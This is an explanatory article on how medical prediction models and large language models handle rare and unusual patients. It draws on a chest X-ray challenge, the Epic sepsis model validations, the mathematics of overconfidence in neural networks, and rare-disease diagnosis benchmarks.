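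*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how performance on chest X-rays changes as findings become rarer. The competition gave teams 142,928 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, with labels extracted automatically from radiologists' reports. Their models had to identify 30 findings in 1,400 test X-rays, whose labels radiologists had reviewed. Seventy-two teams registered and 21 submitted final predictions.

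The organisers scored each finding by average precision. They ranked the images by the model's score and, at each image that really showed the finding, calculated the share of images up to that point that showed it. The average of those shares is 1 if every true case comes first. These are the mean scores of the six teams in the published comparison:

| Team | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (0.1–1%) | Very rare (under 0.1%) |
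|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 | 0.826 |
| B | 0.736 | 0.489 | 0.455 | 0.328 |
| C | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.435 | 0.381 |
| D | 0.690 | 0.429 | 0.359 | 0.347 |
| E | 0.661 | 0.384 | 0.368 | 0.258 |
| F | 0.568 | 0.281 | 0.157 | 0.038 |

Five of the six teams scored little more than half as high on very rare findings as on common ones, or lower. Team A, which won, did better on very rare findings than on common ones. Dong and colleagues write that performance consistently falls as findings become rarer, but their figures for Team A don't follow that pattern.

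The scores for very rare findings are fragile because they depend on so few images. Judging from the scores for individual findings, this band contains six findings, including emphysema and hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung). Team A had a perfect score on both, while Team B scored 0.121 and 0.013. A finding that appears in fewer than 0.1% of images might appear only once or twice among 1,400. If there is one true case, average precision is 1 divided by its rank, so moving that image from first place to tenth lowers the score from 1 to 0.1. The organisers give no confidence intervals for the bands, and all the teams were tested on the same few images, so the five low scores aren't five independent results. The drop from common to rare findings is better evidence, because it involves more images and appears in all six teams' scores.

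Average precision also tends to be lower for rare findings because it depends on how common the finding is. A random ranking scores roughly the finding's frequency, so about 0.1 for a finding in 10% of images and 0.001 for one in 0.1%. *Early Prediction of Cardiogenic Shock Using Machine Learning* describes a model that ranked patients with heart failure less well than patients in general (AUROC 0.81 compared with 0.87). But the model scored higher for them on a closely related precision measure (0.57 compared with 0.32), because the outcome was about seven times as common in that group. Some of the decline in the table could therefore appear even if the models recognised every finding equally well.

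Scores depend on how a finding looks as well as how common it is. Four teams scored between 0.69 and 0.96 on the azygos lobe, a harmless variation in the shape of the right lung that falls in the very rare band. No team scored above 0.13 on masses, which were more common and can be cancer.

Most of these teams had tried to compensate for rarity. Team A reweighted the loss and showed its model rare findings more often, and Team E also used balanced sampling. Team B listed no such strategy for this task, but it came second overall and did about as well on very rare findings as Teams C and D, which used a loss designed for imbalanced data. The teams also differed in their networks and in the data they had used beforehand, so their results don't isolate the effect of reweighting.

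### Giving rare cases more weight

Oversampling repeats rare cases in the training data, which is much the same as giving them more weight. Undersampling discards common cases, and a popular method called SMOTE creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* compared all three with no correction in logistic regression models. Each method made the models strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome, and none improved the AUROC. The methods balanced sensitivity and specificity better, but moving the decision threshold had about the same effect.

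The distortion can be large. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, SMOTE raised a logistic regression model's average calibration error from about 2 percentage points to 18. The evidence on ranking patients by risk is more mixed. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* cites one study in which a combination of resampling methods improved detection of rare deaths after surgery, and others that found poor calibration.

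Those studies concern rare outcomes. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and Wong, 2026) examines groups of patients, using simulations that varied each group's size and event rate. Under some conditions, reweighting reduced the underestimation of risk in one group but introduced it in another, while overall accuracy hardly changed. This held for six types of model. A developer can recalibrate a model after reweighting it, but in the worked example that would return everyone's prediction to 5.55%.

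Focal loss gives extra weight to cases the model gets wrong, whether or not they are rare. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, a case with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and a case with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. If 990 common patients have p = 0.9 and 10 rare patients have p = 0.1, focal loss raises the rare patients' share of the total loss from 18% to 95%.

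Azhir and colleagues object that the bias towards common cases persists when prevalence is far below 1%. The same arithmetic supports this. With one rare patient in 10,000, focal loss raises that patient's share from 0.2% to about 15%, but the common patients still dominate. Focal loss also gives more weight to patients with a wrong diagnosis in the record, because the model appears to get them wrong too. This is a serious drawback for rare diseases, which doctors often misdiagnose at first.

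### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers can also stop minimising the average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

θ* = arg min over θ of [max over groups g of (average loss in group g)]

In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, this made no difference on the face data at first, because the network already fitted every group's training cases. It worked once they also stopped training early, before the network could fit every training case. Compared with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose from 60% to 86% for birds, from 41% to 88% for faces and from 66% to 78% for sentences. Average accuracy fell by about four, three and one percentage points respectively.

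For many medical uses that would be a good trade. But group DRO requires the developer to know which group each training patient belongs to, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the records often lack the information needed to define the group the model fails on. Group DRO also can't separate patients with the same recorded features. In the worked example, it would give all 1,000 patients a risk of 50%, where the two groups' losses are equal.

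Sometimes there is little to correct. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found gaps of less than 2 percentage points between age and sex groups on skin images. Most models, including those with ordinary training, did well on both performance and fairness.

### Who sets the weights?

Azhir and colleagues propose a compromise that weights patients by clinical importance. Each patient gets a baseline weight plus amounts for the risk of death, the value of the case for discovery, and equity. To protect everyone else, they suggest minimising:

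E[L_common] + λE[L_rare], subject to P_common ≥ P_baseline

Here λ sets the importance of rare cases and P is performance. Performance on common cases must not fall below a chosen baseline. The paper reports no experiment with this method.

If each E is an average within its own group, even λ = 1 gives the ten rare patients in the worked example as much total weight as the other 990, which raises the prediction for everyone from 5.55% to 32.5%. The baseline would prevent this if it required risk estimates for common patients to stay as accurate as under ordinary training, but it would then rule out any increase. A hospital that wanted a higher prediction would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for common patients.

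Azhir and colleagues say that no algorithm can decide, for example, that giant cell myocarditis deserves a λ of 10 and another rare disease a λ of 2. They propose that committees of clinicians, patient representatives, health economists and ethicists set these values, much as similar committees write treatment guidelines. The committees would record their reasons and revise the values as evidence changed. Anyone who wanted λ close to zero would have to justify it. Azhir and colleagues accept average performance as the default for routine screening.

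Publishing the weights would be an improvement, since ordinary training already weights groups by their size and nobody has to justify that choice. But different hospitals have good reason to want different values. Azhir and colleagues expect a referral centre for rare heart disease to choose a higher λ than a community hospital would. A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it, so in practice the manufacturer would choose λ for both.

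### Measuring the gap

A committee would also need to know how badly a model treats rare cases. Azhir and colleagues propose two measures:

Rare Case Performance Gap = P_common − P_rare

Rare-Case Calibration Error = E[|P(correct | rare, confidence) − confidence|]

The pneumothorax model's performance is 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, a gap of 0.17. In the worked example, the model predicts survival with 94.45% confidence, but only 40% of the rare patients survive, so its calibration error is about 54 percentage points for them, compared with about half a point for the common patients.

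Both measures are simple enough for a manufacturer to report, but they require enough rare patients in the test set, which is often the hardest part. The performance gap also shrinks if the model gets worse for common patients, so it is best to report both groups' scores alongside the difference. Average precision is a poor choice for P because it changes with frequency. By that measure, the winner of the chest X-ray competition would have a negative gap.

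One proposed index for deciding which conditions to monitor multiplies 1/prevalence by a clinical utility score, with a suggested threshold of, for example, 100. The utility score has no stated scale, and the index grows without limit as prevalence falls. A harmless trait found in one person in a million would pass the threshold with a utility score of only 0.001.

*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes a measure borrowed from finance, the expected harm among the worst 5% of prediction failures, which does not require anyone to name the groups. In the paper's simulation, this measure rose from 0.08 to 0.28 over a year while the AUROC stayed around 0.83. It would suit a problem that affects a few percent of patients. But a group that includes one in 1,000 patients could make up at most 2% of the worst 5% of all predictions, so harm to that group could have little effect even on this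 measure.

### Learning from a few examples

A model pretrained on a large collection of other data may need fewer examples of a rare condition. *Development and Validation of a Personalized Model With Transfer Learning* tested a version of this for acute kidney injury by adapting a general hospital model to 20 high-risk subgroups. Many factors that predicted kidney injury well in the whole population were much weaker predictors within the subgroups. When both models used the 20 strongest predictors, adaptation recovered some of the lost performance, raising the AUROC in the subgroups from 0.61 to 0.65, which is still poor.

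Few-shot learning uses even less data. In a common version, a pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the software averages the lists for a few labelled examples into a prototype. It then compares each new image with the prototype. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) explains that a single average can mislead when the task is to outline an organ or tumour, because the same structure can look very different between patients and scanners, so the examples may not form a single cluster. Several prototypes can capture this variety better, but only if the examples contain it.

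Pretraining did not guarantee good results in the chest X-ray competition either. Team D started with a network pretrained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays and still scored 0.347 on very rare findings. Zhu also warns that developers calibrate a model's confidence on typical cases, so that confidence is least reliable on the rare cases that few-shot learning is meant to handle.

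## What does a prediction model do with a patient unlike those it learned from?

A classifier is a model that assigns each patient to one of a fixed set of categories. It runs the same calculation on any record or image, so it gives an answer even when the patient's illness is not among those categories. Its confidence in that answer can be high, because the usual calculation compares the categories with each other and doesn't check whether any of them fits.

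### Why there is always an answer

Imagine a model that sorts cases of ARDS by cause, and suppose its developers gave it only two causes, infection and trauma. It calculates a score for each cause from the patient's record. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(infection) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

Here s₁ is the score for infection, s₂ is the score for trauma, and e is about 2.718. With scores of 4 and 1, the formula gives 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7), or 95%.

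The two probabilities always add up to 100%, because each is a share of the same total. The Bactrim patient's lungs apparently failed for neither reason, but this model would still divide 100% between infection and trauma. The probabilities would not show that both scores were low. Scores of −5 and −8 also give 95%, because only the difference between them affects the result.

Developers can add a category for other causes, which helps if the training data contain enough of them. But the model learns that category from examples too, and a new drug reaction may resemble infection more than any of those examples. Software can also score each diagnosis separately, so that every probability can be low, but a scan that shows an unfamiliar disease may then get the same result as a healthy one.

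Risk scores have the same limitation, since they divide 100% between an event happening and not happening. The lack of an alert for the Bactrim patient was itself the early-warning system's output. Large language models can write anything, but they also have trouble with a fixed list of options. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed medical exam questions so that the correct choice became "none of the other answers". The accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third.

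### Confidence far from the data

If both scores in the ARDS example triple, from 4 and 1 to 12 and 3, the predicted probability of infection rises from 95% to 99.99%. Scores can grow like this when a patient's measurements go beyond anything in the training data.

Suppose a hypothetical model predicts bacterial infection from one blood test, C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation. It calculates the log-odds of infection as (CRP − 100) / 50, and nobody in its training data had a CRP above 300. At 300 the log-odds are 4, a probability of 98%. At 600 they are 10, or 99.995%. If somebody types 3,000 by mistake, the predicted probability is practically 100%. The last two predictions come from extending a straight line beyond the training data, so no training patient supports them.

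*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a common type of neural network behaves in much the same way. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLUs divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region, every category's score is a linear function of the input, like the line in the CRP example.

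The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a larger and larger number α, which moves it along a straight line away from zero. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. There, the score for category k is:

s_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

The weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows linearly with α. The softmax then pushes the probability of the leading category towards 100%. This happens for almost every starting point x, as long as no two categories have identical weights in that region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition.

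They also tested it by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images until a network classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.

Two common precautions do not help with such inputs. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant, slows the growth in confidence but does not stop it. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a doctor misses these inputs because the model gives them high confidence scores.

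Other kinds of model behave differently. Radial basis function networks calculate their scores from the distance between a new case and the training cases. Hein and colleagues showed that, far from the training data, these networks give every category about the same probability. Models built from decision trees, such as the newer sepsis model described below, split each measurement at cut-off values, so they do not extend a line beyond the training data. A tree model trained on CRP values up to 300 would give the same answer at 3,000 as at 300. Its confidence would not grow, but it would still give an unfamiliar patient the prediction for the nearest familiar ones.

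The theorem matters less for medical images than it might seem. It needs inputs that can grow without limit, and pixels have a maximum brightness, so Hein and colleagues say it does not directly apply to images. They therefore measured confidence on ordinary pictures too. These are the average confidences of the network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle, before and after extra training meant to reduce its confidence on unfamiliar images:

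| Pictures shown to the network | Ordinary training | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures of the ten kinds | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Everyday photographs from another collection | 76% | 76% |
| Blurred random noise | 83% | 10% |

A network that rated all ten categories equally likely would have a confidence of 10%. After ordinary training, the network's confidence was lower on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones, so it helped somewhat to tell them apart. But a confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the familiar pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

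In the extra training, Hein and colleagues taught the network to give equal probabilities on noise, including noise they had altered to raise the network's confidence. This worked well for noise and house numbers, but it did not change the average confidence on the other everyday photographs, which were much more like the training pictures. Most unusual patients probably resemble those photographs more than they resemble noise. The Bactrim patient had failing lungs like any other patient with ARDS, but her history and negative tests set her apart.

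### Shortcuts

A model can also fail on a patient with a familiar disease if it learned to recognise something that merely accompanies the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The hip-fracture model that relied on the scanner and the technician is an example. Such a model can do well in testing, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients. Staff take a portable machine to the 200 who are too ill to leave their beds, and 60 of them have pneumonia. The other 800 walk to the X-ray room, and 24 of them have pneumonia. A model that flags every image from the portable machine would catch 60 of the 84 cases (71%) and correctly clear 776 of the 916 patients without pneumonia (85%). Its AUROC would be 0.78, although it used no information about anyone's lungs.

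At a second hospital that used portable machines for everybody, the model would flag every patient, and its AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing. The link between the machine and the disease came from the first hospital's habits, so it does not carry over to a hospital with different ones. Even at the first hospital, the shortcut misses all 24 people with pneumonia who were well enough to walk, though a test set from that hospital would still give the reassuring average.

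The chest X-ray model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied may have learned a shortcut of this kind, because it did worse on collapsed lungs without a chest drain. A model that recognised only drains could have found four in five of the collapsed lungs in the test set. The model they studied also used other signs, since it still did much better than guessing on patients without a drain, but the drain probably supplied part of its performance. It would lose most of that benefit in an emergency department, where few patients have a drain yet.

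Health records contain many such shortcuts. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "operational inputs" for inputs that describe how a hospital delivers care. The time of a blood test, for example, depends on the patient's condition but also on the staff and the ward's routine. These inputs can be useful, because a doctor who orders an urgent test has usually seen something worrying. But Youssef and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that a model that uses them will work at another hospital, or at the same hospital later. They would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much the patients and the care differ.

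### The Epic Sepsis Model

The sepsis model that the University of Michigan's hospital turned off in April 2020 had problems before Covid-19. Epic released this first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of these hospitalisations.

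The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Per 1,000 hospitalisations, about 180 had an alert, and a little over 20 of those involved sepsis. About 47 others involved sepsis but had no alert. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* adds that the model "identified only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", the patients for whom an alert would be most useful.

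Much of the gap between the two AUROCs probably comes from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan investigators, said Epic had in essence trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He also said Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about the definition.

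The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, which is the riskiest kind of operational input. An antibiotic order is good evidence that a doctor already suspects an infection, so including it can raise a model's AUROC, but the resulting alert gives the doctor little new information. If a patient's symptoms are so unusual that nobody suspects sepsis, there is no order to raise the score.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in external validations of this version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's other prediction tools, such as those for readmission and missed appointments, also did worse, and less consistently, in outside studies than in the company's own.

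Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each health system can train it on its own records. Youssef and colleagues welcomed the move away from one model for everybody. Adoption has been gradual. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

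Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the old version at every site, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. To compare the sites, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

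| Health system | AUROC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan but at none of the other three, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more cases than it expected or get many more false alerts. Even at the chosen thresholds, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

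The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, which contributed only specialist referral hospitals. These hospitals take the most complicated patients, so the model may have done worse because unusual patients are harder for it. But more of their sepsis cases also began after admission, and other research has found that such cases are harder to predict, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

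The new version's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour. The AUROCs in the table therefore exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The doctors in that study received the alerts, which could have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics. Because those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the alerts could have made the model look more accurate. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests the effect was small. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the new version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a US health system, without showing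 clinicians its scores.

Over 198,494 visits, the model's AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis was used. These figures make the model look better than it is, because about two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, very few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 under the definition used to train the model. A model can get a high overall AUROC by separating the obviously well from the ill, which doctors can usually do without help.

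The new version still improves on the old one. At one threshold, Dutta and colleagues found that it caught 82% of sepsis cases and would have required staff to evaluate about nine patients for each true case. At Michigan in 2018–19, the old version required about eight evaluations per case but caught only a third of cases. Sepsis was also less common in the Mass General Brigham data, which makes a given positive predictive value harder to reach.

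The new version may still depend on doctors' suspicions, because its inputs include drugs given, procedures and nurses' assessments. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC for the definition of sepsis used in training did not fall. When they counted only those made before the first order for lactate, another test for suspected sepsis, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75. But average precision, which depends on how common the condition is, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restriction may also have changed which patients they were comparing.

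Local training adapts the model to a hospital's practices but helps much less with rare patients. Dutta and colleagues trained the new version on about 250,000 visits. If 1 visit in 2,000 involved a particular rare disease, the data would include about 125 such visits, and only about four of those would involve sepsis if it occurred at the average rate. Both evaluations compared performance by sex, race and ethnicity, but neither reported how well the model predicted sepsis in patients with a rare disease, and neither measured whether its alerts saved lives.

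### Familiar and unfamiliar places

The Epic studies followed one product. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, reviewed 171 studies of medical AI that regulators had approved or hospitals had put into use, with 209,772 patients in all. They compared the accuracy of AI and clinicians on the same cases:

| Setting | AI | Clinicians | P value |
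|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7% | 77.8% | < 0.001 |
| In-distribution | 82.9% | 77.3% | < 0.001 |
| Out-of-distribution | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |

AI was more accurate than clinicians in familiar settings but not in unfamiliar ones. AI accuracy was 8.8 percentage points lower in the unfamiliar settings, while clinicians' accuracy was only 1 point lower, which makes it less likely that harder cases alone explain AI's lower accuracy. However, the figures for familiar and unfamiliar settings came from different studies, so they don't show what happens when the same model moves to an unfamiliar setting.

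The P value of 0.45 means that the clinicians' small lead could easily be due to chance, but it does not show that AI and clinicians were equally good. The paper does not give the number of out-of-distribution studies, so it is hard to judge how large a difference the comparison could have missed. The clinicians' overall accuracy, 77.8%, is also higher than their accuracy in either setting, so either some comparisons belonged to neither setting or one of the figures is wrong.

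"Out-of-distribution" here means that researchers tested a model in a different country or city from where it was developed, and "in-distribution" means the same country or city. These definitions leave it unclear how to classify a model moved between two cities in one country. More importantly, a change of place is only a proxy for an unusual patient. An ordinary case of pneumonia in a new city counts as out-of-distribution, while the Bactrim patient would count as in-distribution if her hospital's early-warning system came from the same city. The review is good evidence that a model's results in one place may not hold in another, but it does not directly measure accuracy on rare patients.

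Location still matters, because most of the studies come from a few countries. Of the 164 that reported where their patients were, 47 were from China and 31 from the United States. High-income and upper-middle-income countries supplied 95% of the studies, and low-income countries supplied none. Inequality between countries was 0.97 on a scale from 0 (every country has an equal share of the studies) to 1 (one country has them all). In China and the United States, AI was 5.5 points more accurate than clinicians. In all other countries combined, its lead was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

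Chen and colleagues argue that AI remains useful where it no longer outperforms clinicians, because a tool as accurate as a competent doctor could help a region with few doctors. The argument is reasonable, but their figures for lower-middle-income countries give it little support. AI was right 76.7% of the time there and clinicians 82.2%. The difference is not statistically significant, but only about eight studies came from those countries, so even a real deficit of 5.5 points could have failed to reach significance. Chen and colleagues also warn that clinicians in poorly equipped hospitals may be a low standard for comparison.

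Other limits also affect all of the review's figures. Its search ended in January 2024, so it covers few language models and nothing released since. It left out 339 otherwise eligible studies because they lacked data on patients or performance, and it relies on published work, which may favour successful products.

Chen and colleagues also cite research in which AI had a larger advantage over clinicians on rare diseases than on common ones. This is consistent with the evidence on edge cases, because a model built to diagnose a rare disease has patients with that disease in its training data. A patient who would baffle most doctors may therefore be an ordinary case for the model.

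## Do large language models cope better with unusual cases?

A sepsis model trained on one hospital's records can learn nothing about a drug reaction that never happened there. Large language models are trained on much broader text, including medical papers and case reports from many countries, so they may have some information about a disease that does not appear in a given hospital's records. Some systems also search the literature and genetic databases while they work on a case. In tests, this has helped a lot with previously described rare diseases, but much less with patients whose own doctors had been unable to diagnose them.

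### Rare facts in the training text

An LLM can fail to produce a fact when it is needed, even if the fact was in its training text. LLMs learn to predict the next word of text, and Badhe and colleagues point out that a generic guess often gives a lower loss than a specific but rare answer. In their example, a model predicts that somebody born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. Similarly, a model might attribute the Bactrim patient's ARDS to sepsis.

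A model can also give the right answer some probability and never write it. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, and a common setting keeps only the most likely words, enough to reach a combined probability of, say, 90%. Suppose a model gives sepsis 60%, pneumonia 25%, trauma 10% and a drug reaction 3%. The first three total 95%, which is past the cutoff, so the software discards the drug reaction however often a doctor repeats the question. Asking for a list of ten diagnoses avoids this problem, because the model has to continue after naming the common ones.

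Language models also have more trouble learning the names of rare diseases, because the software splits unfamiliar words into more fragments. A disease first described after training ended is missing from the training data. Badhe and colleagues cite the MIMIC-RD study, in which open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt contained the relevant signs.

Retrieval, which looks up the patient's signs in a database and adds the results to the prompt, avoids some of these problems because the system depends less on what the model retained from training. The model still has to search for the right information and recognise it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model further on solved cases, looks less reliable. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found that it improved results on familiar kinds of cases but often worsened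 them on unfamiliar groups, including a collection of rare diseases.

### Tests on published cases

In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Reese, Chimirri and colleagues tested seven LLMs on 5,213 published cases of genetic disease. The prompts listed each patient's age, sex and signs but no genetic results. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024), ranked the right diagnosis first for 23.6% of patients and in its top ten for 36.8%. The figures for Exomiser, an older program that compares a patient's signs with stored disease profiles, were 35.5% and 58.5%. The three specialised medical LLMs all did worse than the general ones.

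The Monarch Initiative, which built Exomiser, also hosts code for this comparison, so the test isn't entirely neutral. But the scoring didn't require more precision than an LLM could offer. If a patient had the second subtype of a disease, for example, naming the disease counted as correct.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, seem to do better on unusual cases. *DxDirector* reports results on RareArena, a set of 22,901 cases covering 4,597 rare diseases. GPT-4o (May 2024) got 24% right, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o3-mini (January 2025) got 30% and 33%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained to run the whole diagnostic process got 36%.

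*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, June 2025) first described DeepRare, the best-known system for rare diseases. DeepRare combines LLMs with more than 40 specialised tools and accepts written notes, standardised lists of signs and genetic results. Using lists of signs, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases on average, about 24 percentage points ahead of the next-best method. Among 168 patients with more than one kind of data, it did so for 69.1%, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser, a difference of about 22 patients.

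Zhao and colleagues also report that experts agreed with 95.4% of the system's reasoning chains. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that ten specialists reviewed 180 cases and scored the accuracy of the references. This differs from diagnostic accuracy, because a system can cite real and relevant papers and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

How DeepRare compares with doctors is less clear. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that it can outperform experienced clinicians, but the abstract by Zhao and colleagues gives figures only for its advantage over other software. The result of any such comparison depends heavily on how the test is set up. A specialist who may only read a list of signs can't examine the patient, ask about the family or order another test, which are a large part of a specialist's work.

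### The same model with and without help

It is hard to tell from most of these results whether the performance comes from the language model or the tools around it. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) separated the two by running the same models with and without their system, liteOdyssey.

The system consists of a set of database tools and a long written procedure. The model starts from the patient's most specific signs, lists candidate genes and sets out the evidence for and against each disease. If confidence is low or some signs remain unexplained, the procedure requires a search for recently described diseases. Before answering, the model compares the leading candidate with rarer diseases that fit the details better.

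To write the procedure, Nguyen and colleagues started with the steps that experts follow and ran the model on 50 published cases. A second model looked for the point where each attempt went wrong, and clinicians decided which corrections to accept. The corrections went into the written procedure rather than the model's parameters, so a doctor can read and edit them.

These are the shares of patients for whom the right diagnosis came first. Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 for the published cases and GPT-5.3 for the last row, both from early 2026:

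| Cases | Model alone | With liteOdyssey |
|---|---|---|
| 370 published cases (LIRICAL) | 35.1% | 58.6% |
| 873 published cases (PhenoPacket Store) | 22.9% | 59.6% |
| Part of the 873: diseases not matched to a standard catalogue | 10.7% | 60.7% |
| 515 patients of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network | 16.7% | 20.4% |

The improvement on the published cases is large. Of the 722 diseases in the first two rows, 679 were absent from the 50 development cases, and the gain on those was about as big, so it doesn't come from studying the same diseases in advance. The procedure also worked with other models. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reached 57.6% on the LIRICAL cases. Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, came within 2.4 points of GPT-5.4 on the PhenoPacket Store, but it reached only 40.3% on LIRICAL and sometimes got stuck in loops until it ran out of computing time.

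### Had the models seen the answers?

Published cases are a poor test of a model if it was trained on them. The patients in the study by Reese and colleagues came from 726 publications, any of which could be in an LLM's training text. Nguyen and colleagues did not use most of their cases to develop the procedure, but those cases may still have been in the data OpenAI used to train GPT-5.4.

The unaided models' low scores suggest that this exposure didn't help them much. If GPT-5.4 had memorised the case reports, it should have recognised more than 23% of the patients in the PhenoPacket Store.

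Retrieval creates a different risk, because a system that searches the literature could find the report from which the researchers took the case. The largest gain in the table is for diseases that were hard to match to the catalogue, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as a sign that they are new or poorly indexed. A useful search tool would produce that pattern, since these are the diseases for which a model most needs to look things up, but so would a tool that found the patient's own case report. Any gain from finding those reports would not carry over to new patients, whose cases have not been published.

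DeepRare can also search a library of 67,795 solved cases. Nguyen and colleagues report that this raised its score on LIRICAL from 39.5% to between 51.6% and 56.0%. Doctors also use past cases to diagnose patients, and the method is legitimate as long as the library doesn't contain the test patients. The search will help less with a patient who resembles none of the solved cases.

### Patients who had defeated their doctors

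The last row of the table is the most relevant to edge cases. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is a US programme for people whom ordinary medical investigation has failed to diagnose. Its specialists eventually diagnosed all 515 patients in the study. Many had atypical illnesses affecting several parts of the body. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 of the cases to adapt their procedure to such patients.

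Even so, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first for only one patient in five. That was about 19 more patients than GPT-5.3 got right alone, an improvement with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 6.8 percentage points. The right disease was in the top five for 31.8% of patients, compared with 25.6% for GPT-5.3 alone.

The software did worse than the network's specialists, but they had advantages. The study included only patients they had solved, and they could examine people and order new tests, while the software worked from a fixed description. The patients' earlier doctors are a fairer comparison, and all of them had failed to find the diagnosis. A list that starts with the right disease one time in five could be useful at that point, provided the doctor doesn't simply accept the first suggestion the other four times. However, some of the signs given to the software may have come from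 the network's own investigation, in which case the earlier doctors had less information.

The drop from about 59% to 20% suggests that a disease can be rare among patients without being unusual for an LLM. Looking up a disease works when it has a good written description and the patient matches that description. Patients usually reach the network because that approach has failed.

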